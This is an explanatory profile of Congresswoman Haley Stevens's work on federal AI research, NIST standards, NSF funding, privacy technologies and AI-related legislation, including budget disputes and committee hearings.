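# Haley Stevens on federal AI research, technical standards and the House AI Task Force

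## Who Haley Stevens is and how a science committee member shapes AI policy

Haley Stevens, a Democrat, has represented part of the Detroit suburbs in the US House of Representatives since January 2019 and leaves the House in January 2027. She has worked on artificial intelligence mainly through the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and has been the senior Democrat on its Research and Technology Subcommittee throughout her time in Congress. The subcommittee oversees two agencies that play a large part in federal AI policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the country's university research, including research on AI.

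### From the auto rescue to Congress

Stevens came to technology policy through car manufacturing. After working on Hillary Clinton's and then Barack Obama's presidential campaigns, she joined the Presidential Task Force on the Auto Industry in 2009, the Obama administration group that kept General Motors and Chrysler alive with emergency loans and took them through bankruptcy. Steven Rattner, the financier who led the effort, made her its chief of staff. Her formal titles at the Treasury Department were "confidential assistant" and "special assistant", both mid-level, according to *Dem Candidate in Michigan Touts 'Chief of Staff' Job*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon.

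How much Stevens did there became a campaign issue. Republicans accused her in 2018 of inflating her résumé. Bridge Michigan (2026) reviewed the evidence when she ran for the Senate and found that she ran day-to-day operations and dealt with public officials and other outside groups, but was not one of the officials who made the key decisions. In Rattner's book about the rescue, she mostly finds office space, arranges meetings, orders lunch and supplies some knowledge of Michigan. Rattner's deputy, Ron Bloom, remembered her as the person who "kind of made everything happen". Jennifer Granholm, who was governor of Michigan at the time and later backed her Senate campaign, gives her some credit for the outcome. Stevens says she spoke up against liquidating Chrysler. These accounts conflict less than the campaign argument suggests. She had a real job close to large decisions, and "chief of staff"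 is a fair name for it if it isn't taken to mean that she decided what happened to Chrysler.

Her next jobs were closer to her later work on the Science Committee. In 2012 she was in Louisville, Kentucky, directing a program on manufacturing innovation and economic growth, according to *Rubbing Elbows*, a year-by-year account of her career by American University, which she attended. In 2014 she moved to Chicago to direct workforce development and manufacturing engagement at the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute, which the Defense Department funded. There she created an online training program in digital manufacturing.

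The Chicago institute belonged to Manufacturing USA, a network in which federal agencies, companies, universities and community colleges share the cost of developing new production technology and training people to use it. Stevens held a hearing on the network within three months of taking office. She said in *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Advanced Manufacturing Hearing* (2019) that it had 14 institutes and that $1 billion in federal commitments had drawn more than $2 billion from other sources.

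It is hard to confirm that Stevens once worked at NIST. In *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (2026), delivered in January, she thanked the agency's staff "as a former NIST employee". American University's account of her career lists no job at NIST, but it has no entries for 2010 and 2011, so it doesn't rule one out. Other federal work may account for some of that gap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *The Honorable Haley Stevens*, credits her with helping to set up an office for the recovery of car-making communities and a White House office of manufacturing policy.

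The best evidence for Stevens's tie to NIST is her 2019 hearing, where she welcomed Mike Molnar as "my former colleague" and said they had worked closely on Manufacturing USA. Molnar leads NIST's Office of Advanced Manufacturing, but he also directs the interagency team that runs the Manufacturing USA network, according to Manufacturing USA's *Mike Molnar, Director*. Someone at a Defense-funded institute in Chicago could therefore have worked with him without being employed by NIST. The published evidence supports the claim that Stevens worked with NIST but doesn't establish that she worked for it.

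### Her posts in the House

Stevens returned to Michigan in 2017 and won her seat in November 2018 with 51.8 percent of the vote, taking a district that a retiring Republican had held. Her posts with a bearing on AI were these:

- Chair of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, 2019 to 2022, while Democrats had the House majority. During that majority she was also vice chair of the full Science Committee.
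- Ranking member of the same subcommittee since 2023. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party.
- Member of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created in 2023.
- Member of the bipartisan House AI Task Force in 2024.

Stevens gave up her House seat to run for the Senate, and on August 4, 2026 she lost the Democratic primary to Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist, by 13,792 votes out of about 1.5 million. She endorsed El-Sayed, but on November 1, two days before the general election, she switched to the Republican candidate, Mike Rogers, who lost. Solender's *Haley Stevens faces push for removal from House Dem caucus* (2026) reported that most of her staff resigned, the state party said she was no longer a member, and some House Democrats wanted her out of their caucus. Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed expelling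 her, according to Political Wire's *Nancy Pelosi Opposes Push to Expel Haley Stevens* (2026), and Stevens was still in the caucus later that month. House rules tie committee seats to caucus membership, and no report of her losing either had appeared by December 8. That day, Mollman's *Haley Stevens has "no regrets" as she prepares to meet Trump* (2026) reported that she was not considering a change of party.

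### NIST and NSF

NIST, a Commerce Department agency with laboratories in Maryland and Colorado, is little known outside industry and science. In *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for NIST FY20 Budget Request Hearing*, Stevens guessed that most members of Congress might not know it either, and used smoke alarms as an example of its work. A manufacturer that wants to show its alarm works needs a test that other laboratories can repeat with the same result. That requires an agreed procedure and often a reference material, which is a sample whose properties NIST has measured carefully enough for others to check their instruments against it. NIST supplies both, calibrates equipment and publishes technical guidance.

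The same need exists in AI. A company may describe its system as accurate or secure, but the description is of little use to a buyer until people agree on how to measure those qualities. NIST works on such methods, alongside cybersecurity, quantum technology and many older subjects. It also manages Manufacturing USA and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose state centers help small and medium-sized manufacturers adopt new technology. Manufacturing Dive put the agency's budget at roughly $1.2 billion in 2025, which is small by federal standards. The Senate confirmed NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in May 2026 as part of a package of nominees that passed by 46 votes to 43 (Manufacturing Dive, 2026).

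NSF, by contrast, awards most of its money as grants. Researchers compete for them by submitting proposals, which outside experts judge in a process called merit review. The Science Committee can shape the agency through legislation, for instance by telling NSF to support a field or set up a new kind of research center, but the agency and its reviewers choose among the proposals.

Stevens has defended that arrangement in public. During Donald Trump's second term, she led an hour of speeches on the House floor against firings at NSF, the removal of its scientific advisory boards and what the speakers saw as political interference in merit review. According to Capitol Releases, eight Democratic colleagues joined her, and fired NSF workers watched from the gallery. Such speeches go into the official record but are not followed by a vote.

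### Hearings, and who controls them

A subcommittee's most visible work is holding hearings. Members question officials and outside experts in public, and the transcript becomes part of the official record. The chair picks the subject and date and invites most of the witnesses. The ranking member can make an opening statement, ask questions and usually invite a witness, but cannot schedule a hearing.

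On April 9, 2019, Stevens presided over the House Science Committee's *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019), a hearing on the White House's budget request for the agency. The request would have cut NIST's research and development by about $300 million and ended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. According to FedScoop, Stevens said it would also eliminate the jobs of about 400 people, 17 percent of the agency's scientists and engineers. NIST's director, Walter Copan, was the witness, so a member of the administration had to answer questions about the plan in public. Stevens did credit the request for raising spending on AI and quantum science.

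Copan returned in March 2020 to discuss a law renewing NIST's programs. The White House had proposed another cut, this time of more than 30 percent. In *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing with NIST Director Walter Copan* (2020), Stevens objected briefly to the cut and then moved on, because as chair she could spend the rest of the session on what she wanted in the new law. Her priorities included repairing NIST's aging buildings and finding better ways to commercialize federal inventions.

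By January 2026, Stevens was in the minority. The Republican majority had called a hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as the witness. Stevens used her opening statement to discuss NIST's budget. The administration wanted to cut it by $325 million, a little over a quarter, and eliminate more than 500 laboratory jobs. She argued that this would hold back the agency's AI work and undercut the plan Kratsios had come to defend. She had only a few minutes to speak and no say over what came next, but her objection was much the same as the one she had made in 2019.

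It is hard to tell how much any of these hearings achieved. Congress didn't go along with either of the early White House budget requests that would have ended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and the program still had 51 centers in 2025. But it has had supporters in both parties for years, and it might well have survived without Stevens's hearings.

### Writing laws without providing money

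As chair, Stevens had more lasting influence through legislation. A bill about NIST or NSF normally goes to the Science Committee first. The committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members propose and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full House. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate, and the president must sign it. Small science bills often don't get that far alone, so their sponsors try to add them to a larger bill. Stevens did this with her NIST for the Future legislation, which became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a large package on semiconductors and research. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Stevens and Tonko Visit NIST*, she describes it as the product of work with Republicans.

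Laws of this type are authorizations. An authorization creates or renews a program, directs an agency how to use it and sets how much may be spent. The money itself comes from an appropriation, a separate law that a different committee writes and that Congress is supposed to pass every year. If an authorization allows NIST $100 million for testing AI systems but the appropriation provides $60 million, NIST can spend only $60 million. The appropriation could also provide nothing, and the authorization would remain in force. This is why the sums in press releases about new science laws are often much larger than what the agencies receive.

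Stevens does not sit on the Appropriations Committee, but she can lobby the people who write its bills and vote on the bills when they reach the House floor. The committee's subcommittee on commerce, justice and science handles the budgets of both NIST and NSF. Every spring, members send the subcommittee's leaders letters requesting money for particular programs, as supporters of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership did in April 2025, but the appropriators can refuse these requests.

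Even after Congress appropriates money, the executive branch may not pay it out. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld funds from ten of the partnership's 51 centers and told them they would get no more. Stevens protested with Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, and Sarah McBride of Delaware, one of the ten states affected. In a joint statement in House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing*, they accused Trump of "gutting American manufacturing".

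Members can also press an agency more formally with an oversight letter, which asks the head of the agency to explain a decision or hand over documents, usually by a certain date. A good letter can bring out facts that reporters, courts or other members then use, but an agency can answer slowly, vaguely or not at all. The committee can compel a reply with a subpoena, but the majority controls subpoenas. Stevens has been in the minority since 2023, so her letters have had to rely mostly on publicity.

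### No power over AI companies

The Science Committee has jurisdiction over federal research outside defense, including the programs of NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy, according to Legisletter's *Haley Stevens*. Other committees handle most regulation of private business. A bill that made AI companies test their models before release, or pay for harm the models caused, would go mainly to the committees on Energy and Commerce or the Judiciary. Stevens could sponsor such a bill and vote on it if it reached the House floor, but her subcommittee would have little or no part in writing it.

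NIST has no such power either. It can publish a method for testing an AI system, but companies are free to ignore it. The method becomes binding only if someone with authority adopts it, for example when a regulator writes it into a rule, a state legislature refers to it in a law, or a government department requires it from suppliers. Stevens could therefore help decide what NIST studied and what guidance it wrote, but other people decided whether anyone had to follow that guidance.

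## Federal money for AI research, manufacturing and workers

Stevens had more say over research and training than over companies. On September 24, 2019, less than nine months into her first term, her subcommittee held a hearing on how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019), she said jobs would "transform, rather than disappear", as AI took over particular tasks and workers moved on to others. She cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could already automate about half of all work activities, and a claim that 65 percent of children then starting school would end up in kinds of job that didn't exist yet. The 65 percent figure is popular but has no known research behind it. Companies in her district were also telling her they couldn't fill their open jobs. She concluded that the country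 needed more training at every level and better data on where work was heading.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, gave that argument a firmer basis. He and his colleagues had broken occupations down into tasks and judged which ones machine learning could do. Of the 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, for example, software was getting good at reading images but was little use for counseling patients. Brynjolfsson therefore expected AI to automate few occupations completely and to leave few unchanged. He worried more about who would get the gains and about productivity growth, which had fallen from 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent since. His argument rested on the AI of 2019, which he described as very far from the full range of human intelligence, and it becomes less reassuring as software becomes able to do more tasks.

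Brynjolfsson recommended better education, taxes more favorable to labor, more federal research, more skilled immigration and support for new businesses. Stevens's subcommittee could act directly on research and, through NSF's programs, on a small part of education. Other committees handled taxes and immigration.

Rebekah Kowalski of the staffing company ManpowerGroup was more upbeat. In her company's research, 87 percent of employers planned to keep or increase their headcount as they adopted digital technology, and 9 percent expected to reduce it. She had also led a team that worked with the Chicago institute where Stevens used to work, by then renamed MXD, on a 2017 study that identified 165 new or greatly changed manufacturing roles. Sue Ellspermann, who ran Indiana's community college system, made the most concrete proposal, which was to let states spend some of their unemployment insurance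 funds on retraining people before they lost their jobs. Indiana's fund had a positive balance of $900 million.

Stevens asked Arthur Lupia of NSF what researchers still didn't know about people working with robots. Lupia said a lot of it came down to trust, because a worker who hits the override button too early disrupts the process, and one who waits too long may let something go wrong. She asked Kowalski how employers could write job descriptions when skills changed so fast. Her question to Brynjolfsson about ethics led to a discussion of bias in hiring, lending and parole. Finally, she asked all four how to balance technical skills with softer ones. Her questions were friendly and open. She didn't follow up on Ellspermann's unemployment insurance idea or ask what should happen to workers for whom retraining failed.

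### The National AI Initiative Act

At the same hearing, Jim Baird of Indiana, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the committee would spend the next few months on a bipartisan bill to support a national AI strategy. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, who chaired the full committee, introduced the bill in March 2020 with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican.

The National AI Initiative Act created a White House office to coordinate AI research across the government and an advisory committee of outside experts. The act gave NSF a legal basis for a network of AI research institutes, which are funded by large, multi-year grants to groups of universities and their partners. It directed NIST to study how to measure trustworthy AI and to write what became the AI Risk Management Framework. It authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for NSF's part and about $390 million for NIST's.

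The House never voted on the bill separately. Its supporters attached it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump vetoed the defense bill over unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

The act was Johnson's bill and a committee product. Stevens's clearest link to it is the hearing on workers, because one provision covers a similar subject. That provision had NSF commission a study of AI and the workforce from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Brynjolfsson co-chaired the panel that published the study in 2024. This overlap makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that Stevens wrote the provision. She has described her own role fairly modestly, telling The 'Gander (2025), a Michigan news site, that she had "worked to pass AI legislation since my first term in Congress".

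### From the NIST bill to the CHIPS and Science Act

Stevens can more fairly take credit for the NIST for the Future Act, which she introduced in 2021 with Johnson, Lucas and Mike Waltz of Florida, by then the subcommittee's senior Republican. It renewed all of NIST's programs. In a joint announcement published by House Science Committee Republicans, Stevens mentioned AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, but also forensic science, natural hazards and greenhouse gas measurements. Waltz and Lucas talked mainly about competition with China, so the bill could attract support for different reasons.

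Its text became the basis of the NIST title of the CHIPS and Science Act, signed in August 2022. The title's AI section, much of which built on the 2020 act, directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including work on accuracy, privacy, security and harmful bias. It also covers measurement research for AI chips and allows NIST to set up testbeds where researchers can look for conditions that make a system fail or leave it open to attack.

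The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $53 billion for semiconductors, mostly to help companies build factories. For most of the science programs, including NIST's AI work, it authorized spending but did not provide the money.

The act authorized about $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. That was about 49 percent of the authorized amount, but still a partial victory for the agency's supporters, because the administration had asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

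### The dispute over NIST's budget

In January 2026, Stevens raised with Michael Kratsios the administration's proposal to cut $150 million from NIST's research and all $175 million from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. More than half of the $325 million total would have come from help for small manufacturers. The budget request that NIST (2025) sent to Congress shows a larger cut of $628 million. It compares the request with 2024, when the agency's total also included about $300 million in earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects.

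Stevens told Kratsios that the cuts would weaken cybersecurity and privacy standards as well as AI work, and that Michigan's manufacturing center had created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024. The program's job figures come largely from surveys of the firms it has helped, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

The administration gave different reasons for the two parts. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the budget described the NIST money as supporting a "radical climate agenda". That description fits one target, the greenhouse gas measurement program that Stevens had praised in 2021. It fits less well with the laboratory programs in atomic spectroscopy and biophysics, which the request would also have reduced or ended, according to the American Ceramic Society. None of these is an AI program, but losing more than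 500 laboratory jobs would have left NIST with fewer people for all its work.

NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote in an October 2025 letter that the manufacturing program was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities", referring to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress' Allocation* quoted the letter. Less than two months later, NIST was inviting applications to run centers in eight states, according to its *MEP Center State Competition* (2025).

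Congress settled the 2026 budget in January. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from a NIST budget presentation (2026). Earmarks are listed separately from the agency's own programs.

| | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
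| Building maintenance and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 |

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent, but nearly all of the increase came from earmarks. Without them, the budget rose by $27 million, a little over 2 percent, and research funding fell slightly. Both figures were still far from what the administration wanted. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same pattern at several other agencies.

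Stevens was on the winning side, but it's hard to give her much of the credit. House appropriators had accepted the 17 percent cut to NIST research, while Senate appropriators had proposed level funding apart from earmarks, and the final figure was close to the Senate's. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reported that lawmakers cited "strong bicameral and bipartisan Congressional support" for the manufacturing program and barred the Commerce Department from reducing the number of centers.

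The administration tried again a few months later with a 2027 budget request that would cut NIST by at least 37 percent, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). If the comparison is with the full 2026 total, removing the earmarks would account for almost all of the cut, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much the laboratories would lose.

### The cancelled chip institute

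Stevens also complained to Kratsios about money that Congress had already provided. The CHIPS and Science Act funded at least one Manufacturing USA institute for semiconductors. NIST ran a competition in 2024 and made the award in January 2025 to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit consortium. Its SMART USA Institute was to work on digital twins, computer models of a machine or production line that let engineers test changes before making them on the real equipment. More than 100 partners had joined by the time NIST ended the award in December.

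The administration said it was refocusing on making the United States the "unrivaled world leader in critical and emerging technologies". Stevens and Zoe Lofgren called that vague. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2025), they inferred from NIST's new call for proposals that the agency was starting to behave like a venture capital fund, backing riskier research in return for shares or intellectual property. One argument for this approach is that taxpayers would get part of any gains. Stevens and Lofgren accepted that the model has its uses, but argued that large chip companies would be unlikely to accept such terms, and that Congress had divided the money among several programs so that it would reach the whole industry.

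They asked what NIST's specific justification was, how it had made the decision, whether the institute could appeal, and how the department would now meet its obligation to fund an institute. They also warned that companies would hesitate to work with an agency that cancels its commitments "on a whim". This worry is reasonable for NIST in particular, because so much of its work depends on companies taking part voluntarily.

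### Private money for NIST

A foundation could give NIST a source of money outside its yearly budget. On April 1, 2025, Stevens and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, which would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). Such a foundation can raise money from companies, charities and individuals and spend it on projects that support the agency. The National Institutes of Health has had one since the 1990s.

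The foundation would help NIST bring its technology to market, work with other countries and support its staff, according to *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Help NIST Lead* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2025). Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a matching bill, and four former NIST directors were among more than 50 supporters. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, said it would bring in resources "without additional taxpayer costs", which helps explain its appeal to Republicans.

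But the companies with the most reason to donate may also be the ones whose products NIST helps people test. If an AI developer paid for research into how to measure AI systems, its competitors might not trust the work even if it were good. The foundation would need to keep donors well away from technical decisions. Private gifts would also be a poor substitute for the $150 million a year that the administration wanted to take from research, because donors can choose what to fund and stop when they like.

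The bill has not become law. Votewiser's *Haley M. Stevens MI Democratic Representative* lists 61 bills and resolutions that she introduced in the current Congress, none of which had been enacted by November 29, 2026. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so another member would have to introduce this one again.

### Jobs, data centers and electricity bills

By the time Stevens ran for the Senate, arguments about AI in Michigan were largely about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. A data center can use as much electricity as a small city. Planet Detroit (2026) cited a May poll in which at least seven in ten Americans opposed having one built near their home. Opinion had been evenly divided the previous September.

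Stevens supported building data centers under certain conditions. In a statement quoted by The 'Gander (2026) in March, she said her "top priority" was keeping costs down for Michigan families and protecting union jobs. At that point she had not published an AI plan, while her two main rivals had each released plans for data centers. None of the leading candidates supported a national moratorium on building data centers, according to Bridge Michigan.

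Her rivals were more willing to regulate AI itself. At a debate in May, Abdul El-Sayed called for treating AI companies as public utilities. State Senator Mallory McMorrow wanted safety tests before AI products went on sale and a tax on commercial AI use to pay for apprenticeships. Stevens said she was eager for Michigan to lead "the moonshot of the 21st Century" (Solis, 2026, *Democratic U.S. Senate candidates spar over AI data centers, AIPAC funding*). She spoke about jobs, competition with China and using the tax code to lower costs.

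She also wrote in Planet Detroit's 2026 candidate survey, "I'm not going to let AI take your job." That promise went well beyond what she had said at the 2019 hearing, where she accepted that there would be job losses and talked about preparing people for different work. Her survey answer offered no policy that could prevent a company from replacing workers with AI, and the bill she mentioned there was about electricity.

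That bill, the Stop Unfair Electricity Prices Act of March 2026, would use federal money to discourage investor-owned utilities from raising rates. In the first year, a utility that sought another rate increase within a year of its last one would lose its Energy Department funding. In the next two years, a utility that raised rates would lose federal funding unless it cut the pay of its five best-paid employees by twice the percentage of the increase, so a 4 percent increase would require an 8 percent pay cut. Stevens overstated the bill's effect when she called it a bill "to stop utility companies from raising rates". State regulators approve the rates, and a utility that received little federal money could accept the penalty and raise them anyway.

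El-Sayed attacked Stevens over her donors as well as policy. He said political groups backed by "big AI" were helping to fund her, according to Cama (2026), in *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test*. Stevens replied that Republicans were helping El-Sayed because they thought he'd be easier to beat, which didn't address his claim. He also said she had taken money from political committees linked to two Michigan utilities, DTE and Consumers Energy. T&D World reported that her campaign denied this and that PBS rated the denial "mostly false".

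On December 1, 2026, four months after losing the primary, Stevens voted for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would speed up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines and other large projects. It sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews, exempts projects in which the federal government has only a limited role, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. It is also meant to make data centers pay for the energy they use. The House passed it 249 to 176, with support from the AFL-CIO and industry groups, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Stevens was one of 46 Democrats who voted for it against their leaders' wishes, by the count in Williams' *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (2026).

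Stevens explained her vote in a post that day, writing that Michigan needed "any path available" to cheaper energy and more housing and that the country could not keep relying on rules from 60 years ago. She pointed out that both of Michigan's Democratic senators had supported the bill and said that federal law would protect residents from rising costs caused by data centers. Whether it does will depend on the details, because a data center can pay for all the electricity it uses while other customers still help pay for the power plants and lines built to serve it.

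Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the bill "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history". In MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, predicted that it would lead to more gas plants for data centers. Oregon's two Democratic senators had tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands. Stevens hoped the bill would also speed up clean energy projects and that Democrats would add climate measures in the next Congress. Trump had yet to sign the bill as of December 3, according to Sweeney's *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

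## NIST standards, privacy research and the AI Safety Institute

Stevens's main argument for standards is that "it's very hard to regulate what you can't measure," as she said at an October 2023 hearing on AI risk. In her prepared remarks (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, 2023), she said that a lot of work remained before anyone could adequately define and measure the risks of AI systems. Those risks depend on how people use a system, so a test that suits financial software may be useless for a chatbot. She also worried that regulators and most companies using AI had too few people who understood the problem.

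Stevens's argument holds better for some rules than for others. A limit on how often medical software may miss a tumor is useless until people agree on how to count the misses. But governments can make companies report accidents, keep records or pay for the harm they cause without waiting for new measurement methods. She also didn't say how good the measurements would have to be before regulation could start, so opponents of regulation could keep asking for more research.

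### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as the National AI Initiative Act had directed. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. Frank Lucas, by then chairman of the House Science Committee, described it in the committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as a tool for industry, universities and every level of government.

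The guide divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to use software that looks for tumors in scans. The hospital governs the risk by deciding who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off. It maps the risk by working out which patients the software will affect and what happens if the software misses a tumor. It then measures how often the software is wrong, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Finally, it manages the risk, perhaps by having a second doctor read the scans on which the software is least reliable. The hospital repeats these steps when the software or its patients change.

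The framework contains no passing score. A hospital that uses it still has to decide how many missed tumors are too many, and another hospital using it could decide differently.

### The September 2022 hearing

Stevens chaired a hearing on NIST's draft AI Risk Management Framework on September 29, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. She praised AI's uses in medicine and driving but said biased systems had already harmed people in credit and housing decisions, according to the hearing transcript (House Science Committee, *Trustworthy AI*, 2023). She wanted to encourage developers to be "thoughtful about what they're putting out into the world".

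Lucas asked Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, how the agency had defined trustworthiness. She said NIST had used workshops, listening sessions and rounds of public comment to reconcile competing definitions as far as possible. Fairness was one part of the definition, she said, but it depends on a society's values and varies by setting. No reference material can settle what counts as fair, so NIST has less basis for a standard than it does with smoke alarms.

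Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, gave an example of measuring the wrong thing. Many states use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but it actually predicts whether the person will be arrested and convicted again. Isbell warned that people who miss the difference can create a feedback loop that makes matters worse without anyone noticing.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, thought the complexity of AI's behavior was growing much faster than people's ability to categorize and regulate it, and asked whether the discussion was converging. "The short answer is no," Isbell said, because the problems were growing exponentially and the solutions only linearly, though he saw real progress on fairness and accountability. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI helps businesses monitor their AI systems, was more hopeful because she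 saw people starting to agree on suitable tests for particular uses.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and wanted NIST to finish its work first. He made an exception for consumer privacy, where the Chamber wanted a national law.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked whether anyone was studying how to get very useful computers without also getting self-aware, ambitious ones. Tabassi knew of no such research at NIST. Isbell knew of no large research program on preventing general intelligence, partly because nobody knew how to build it. In her closing remarks, Stevens asked "are we worried about replacing humanity?" and answered no. She was more interested in how laws could change the culture around AI. Researchers outside government had already spent years on questions close to Sherman's, and 15 months later Stevens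 signed a letter criticizing their methods.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, raised the main objection at the same hearing when he asked Tabassi whether it was naive to think AI guidance could stay voluntary indefinitely. She answered that companies would use the framework if they found it valuable, and that helping to write it gave them a stake in it. That may work for companies that want to be careful, but it gives companies that profit from cutting corners no reason to stop.

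Isbell said that researchers had already developed ways to protect the data inside AI systems, but that few companies used them. He said more would do so only if the market or government policy required it.

Crenshaw said that if a company announces that it follows a guideline and doesn't, enforcement agencies can act against it, so there is "some teeth there". But a company can avoid this by not making such an announcement. Singh wanted government standards that made disclosure mandatory, because her clients were reluctant to publish reports on their AI systems without knowing how their competitors would compare.

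In 2023 Stevens asked how NIST planned to promote the framework in government and business, but she did not propose requiring anyone to use it. The better defense of her position is that voluntary standards can help prepare for regulation. Zoe Lofgren made that argument in 2024, when she told the committee that some regulation might eventually be necessary and would need NIST's expertise.

### Privacy-enhancing technologies

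Stevens applied the same approach to personal data. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people learn from data while limiting what they can find out about any one person. One of the simplest is randomized response, in which people flip a coin to decide whether to answer a question truthfully.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 workers whether they have ever falsified a safety record. Each worker tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth is. If 350 workers say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the 500 or so who answered at random. The other 100 or so come from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20 percent. In general, if the true rate is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4.

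A yes doesn't prove that a worker falsified anything, but it makes it more likely. Someone who has falsified something says yes 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone who hasn't. If 20 percent of workers have done so, a worker who says yes has about a 43 percent chance of being one of them. The random answers also make the result less precise, so the survey would need nearly six times as many people to match the precision of one in which everyone told the truth.

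Stevens's *Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act* would have directed NSF to support research on digital privacy technologies, including their weaknesses and the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. NIST would have worked with companies and researchers on voluntary standards. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2022) specifies no funding amount and does not limit what data companies may collect. Stevens said that Congress had debated privacy laws for years and that her bill would provide the tools to carry out such a law.

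The House passed the bill 401 to 19 on May 11, 2022, MeriTalk reported. It went to the Senate the next day and got no further, according to ProPublica's *Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act* (2021).

Stevens tried again in 2023 with Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Their Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act was nearly the same as the earlier bill, but added research on preventing unwanted location tracking. Stevens said in the floor debate that it would help federal agencies "regulate our artificial intelligence" (Congressional Record, *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*, 2024). The bill covered only research, training, coordination and voluntary standards, so it would not have helped them do that. The House passed it by 354 votes to 36 in April 2024, but it stopped in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*.

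In 2019 Stevens joined Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, in introducing a House bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The House passed it that December, according to Future Caucus' *Deepfakes* (2019). The version that became law a year later was a Senate bill by Catherine Cortez Masto and Jerry Moran, according to LegiScan's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*. The law directs NSF to support research on manipulated content and NIST to support work on the measurements and standards that detection tools need. Stevens' statement that she "helped pass" legislation on deepfakes is fair.

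### The letter about AI safety research

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NIST many new tasks, and in November the agency announced a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and write technical guidance. The institute also planned to pay outside groups for research. On December 14 Stevens wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would choose those groups. Lucas, Lofgren, Mike Collins, Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte also signed, so the letter had the support of both parties' leaders on the full committee and two subcommittees.

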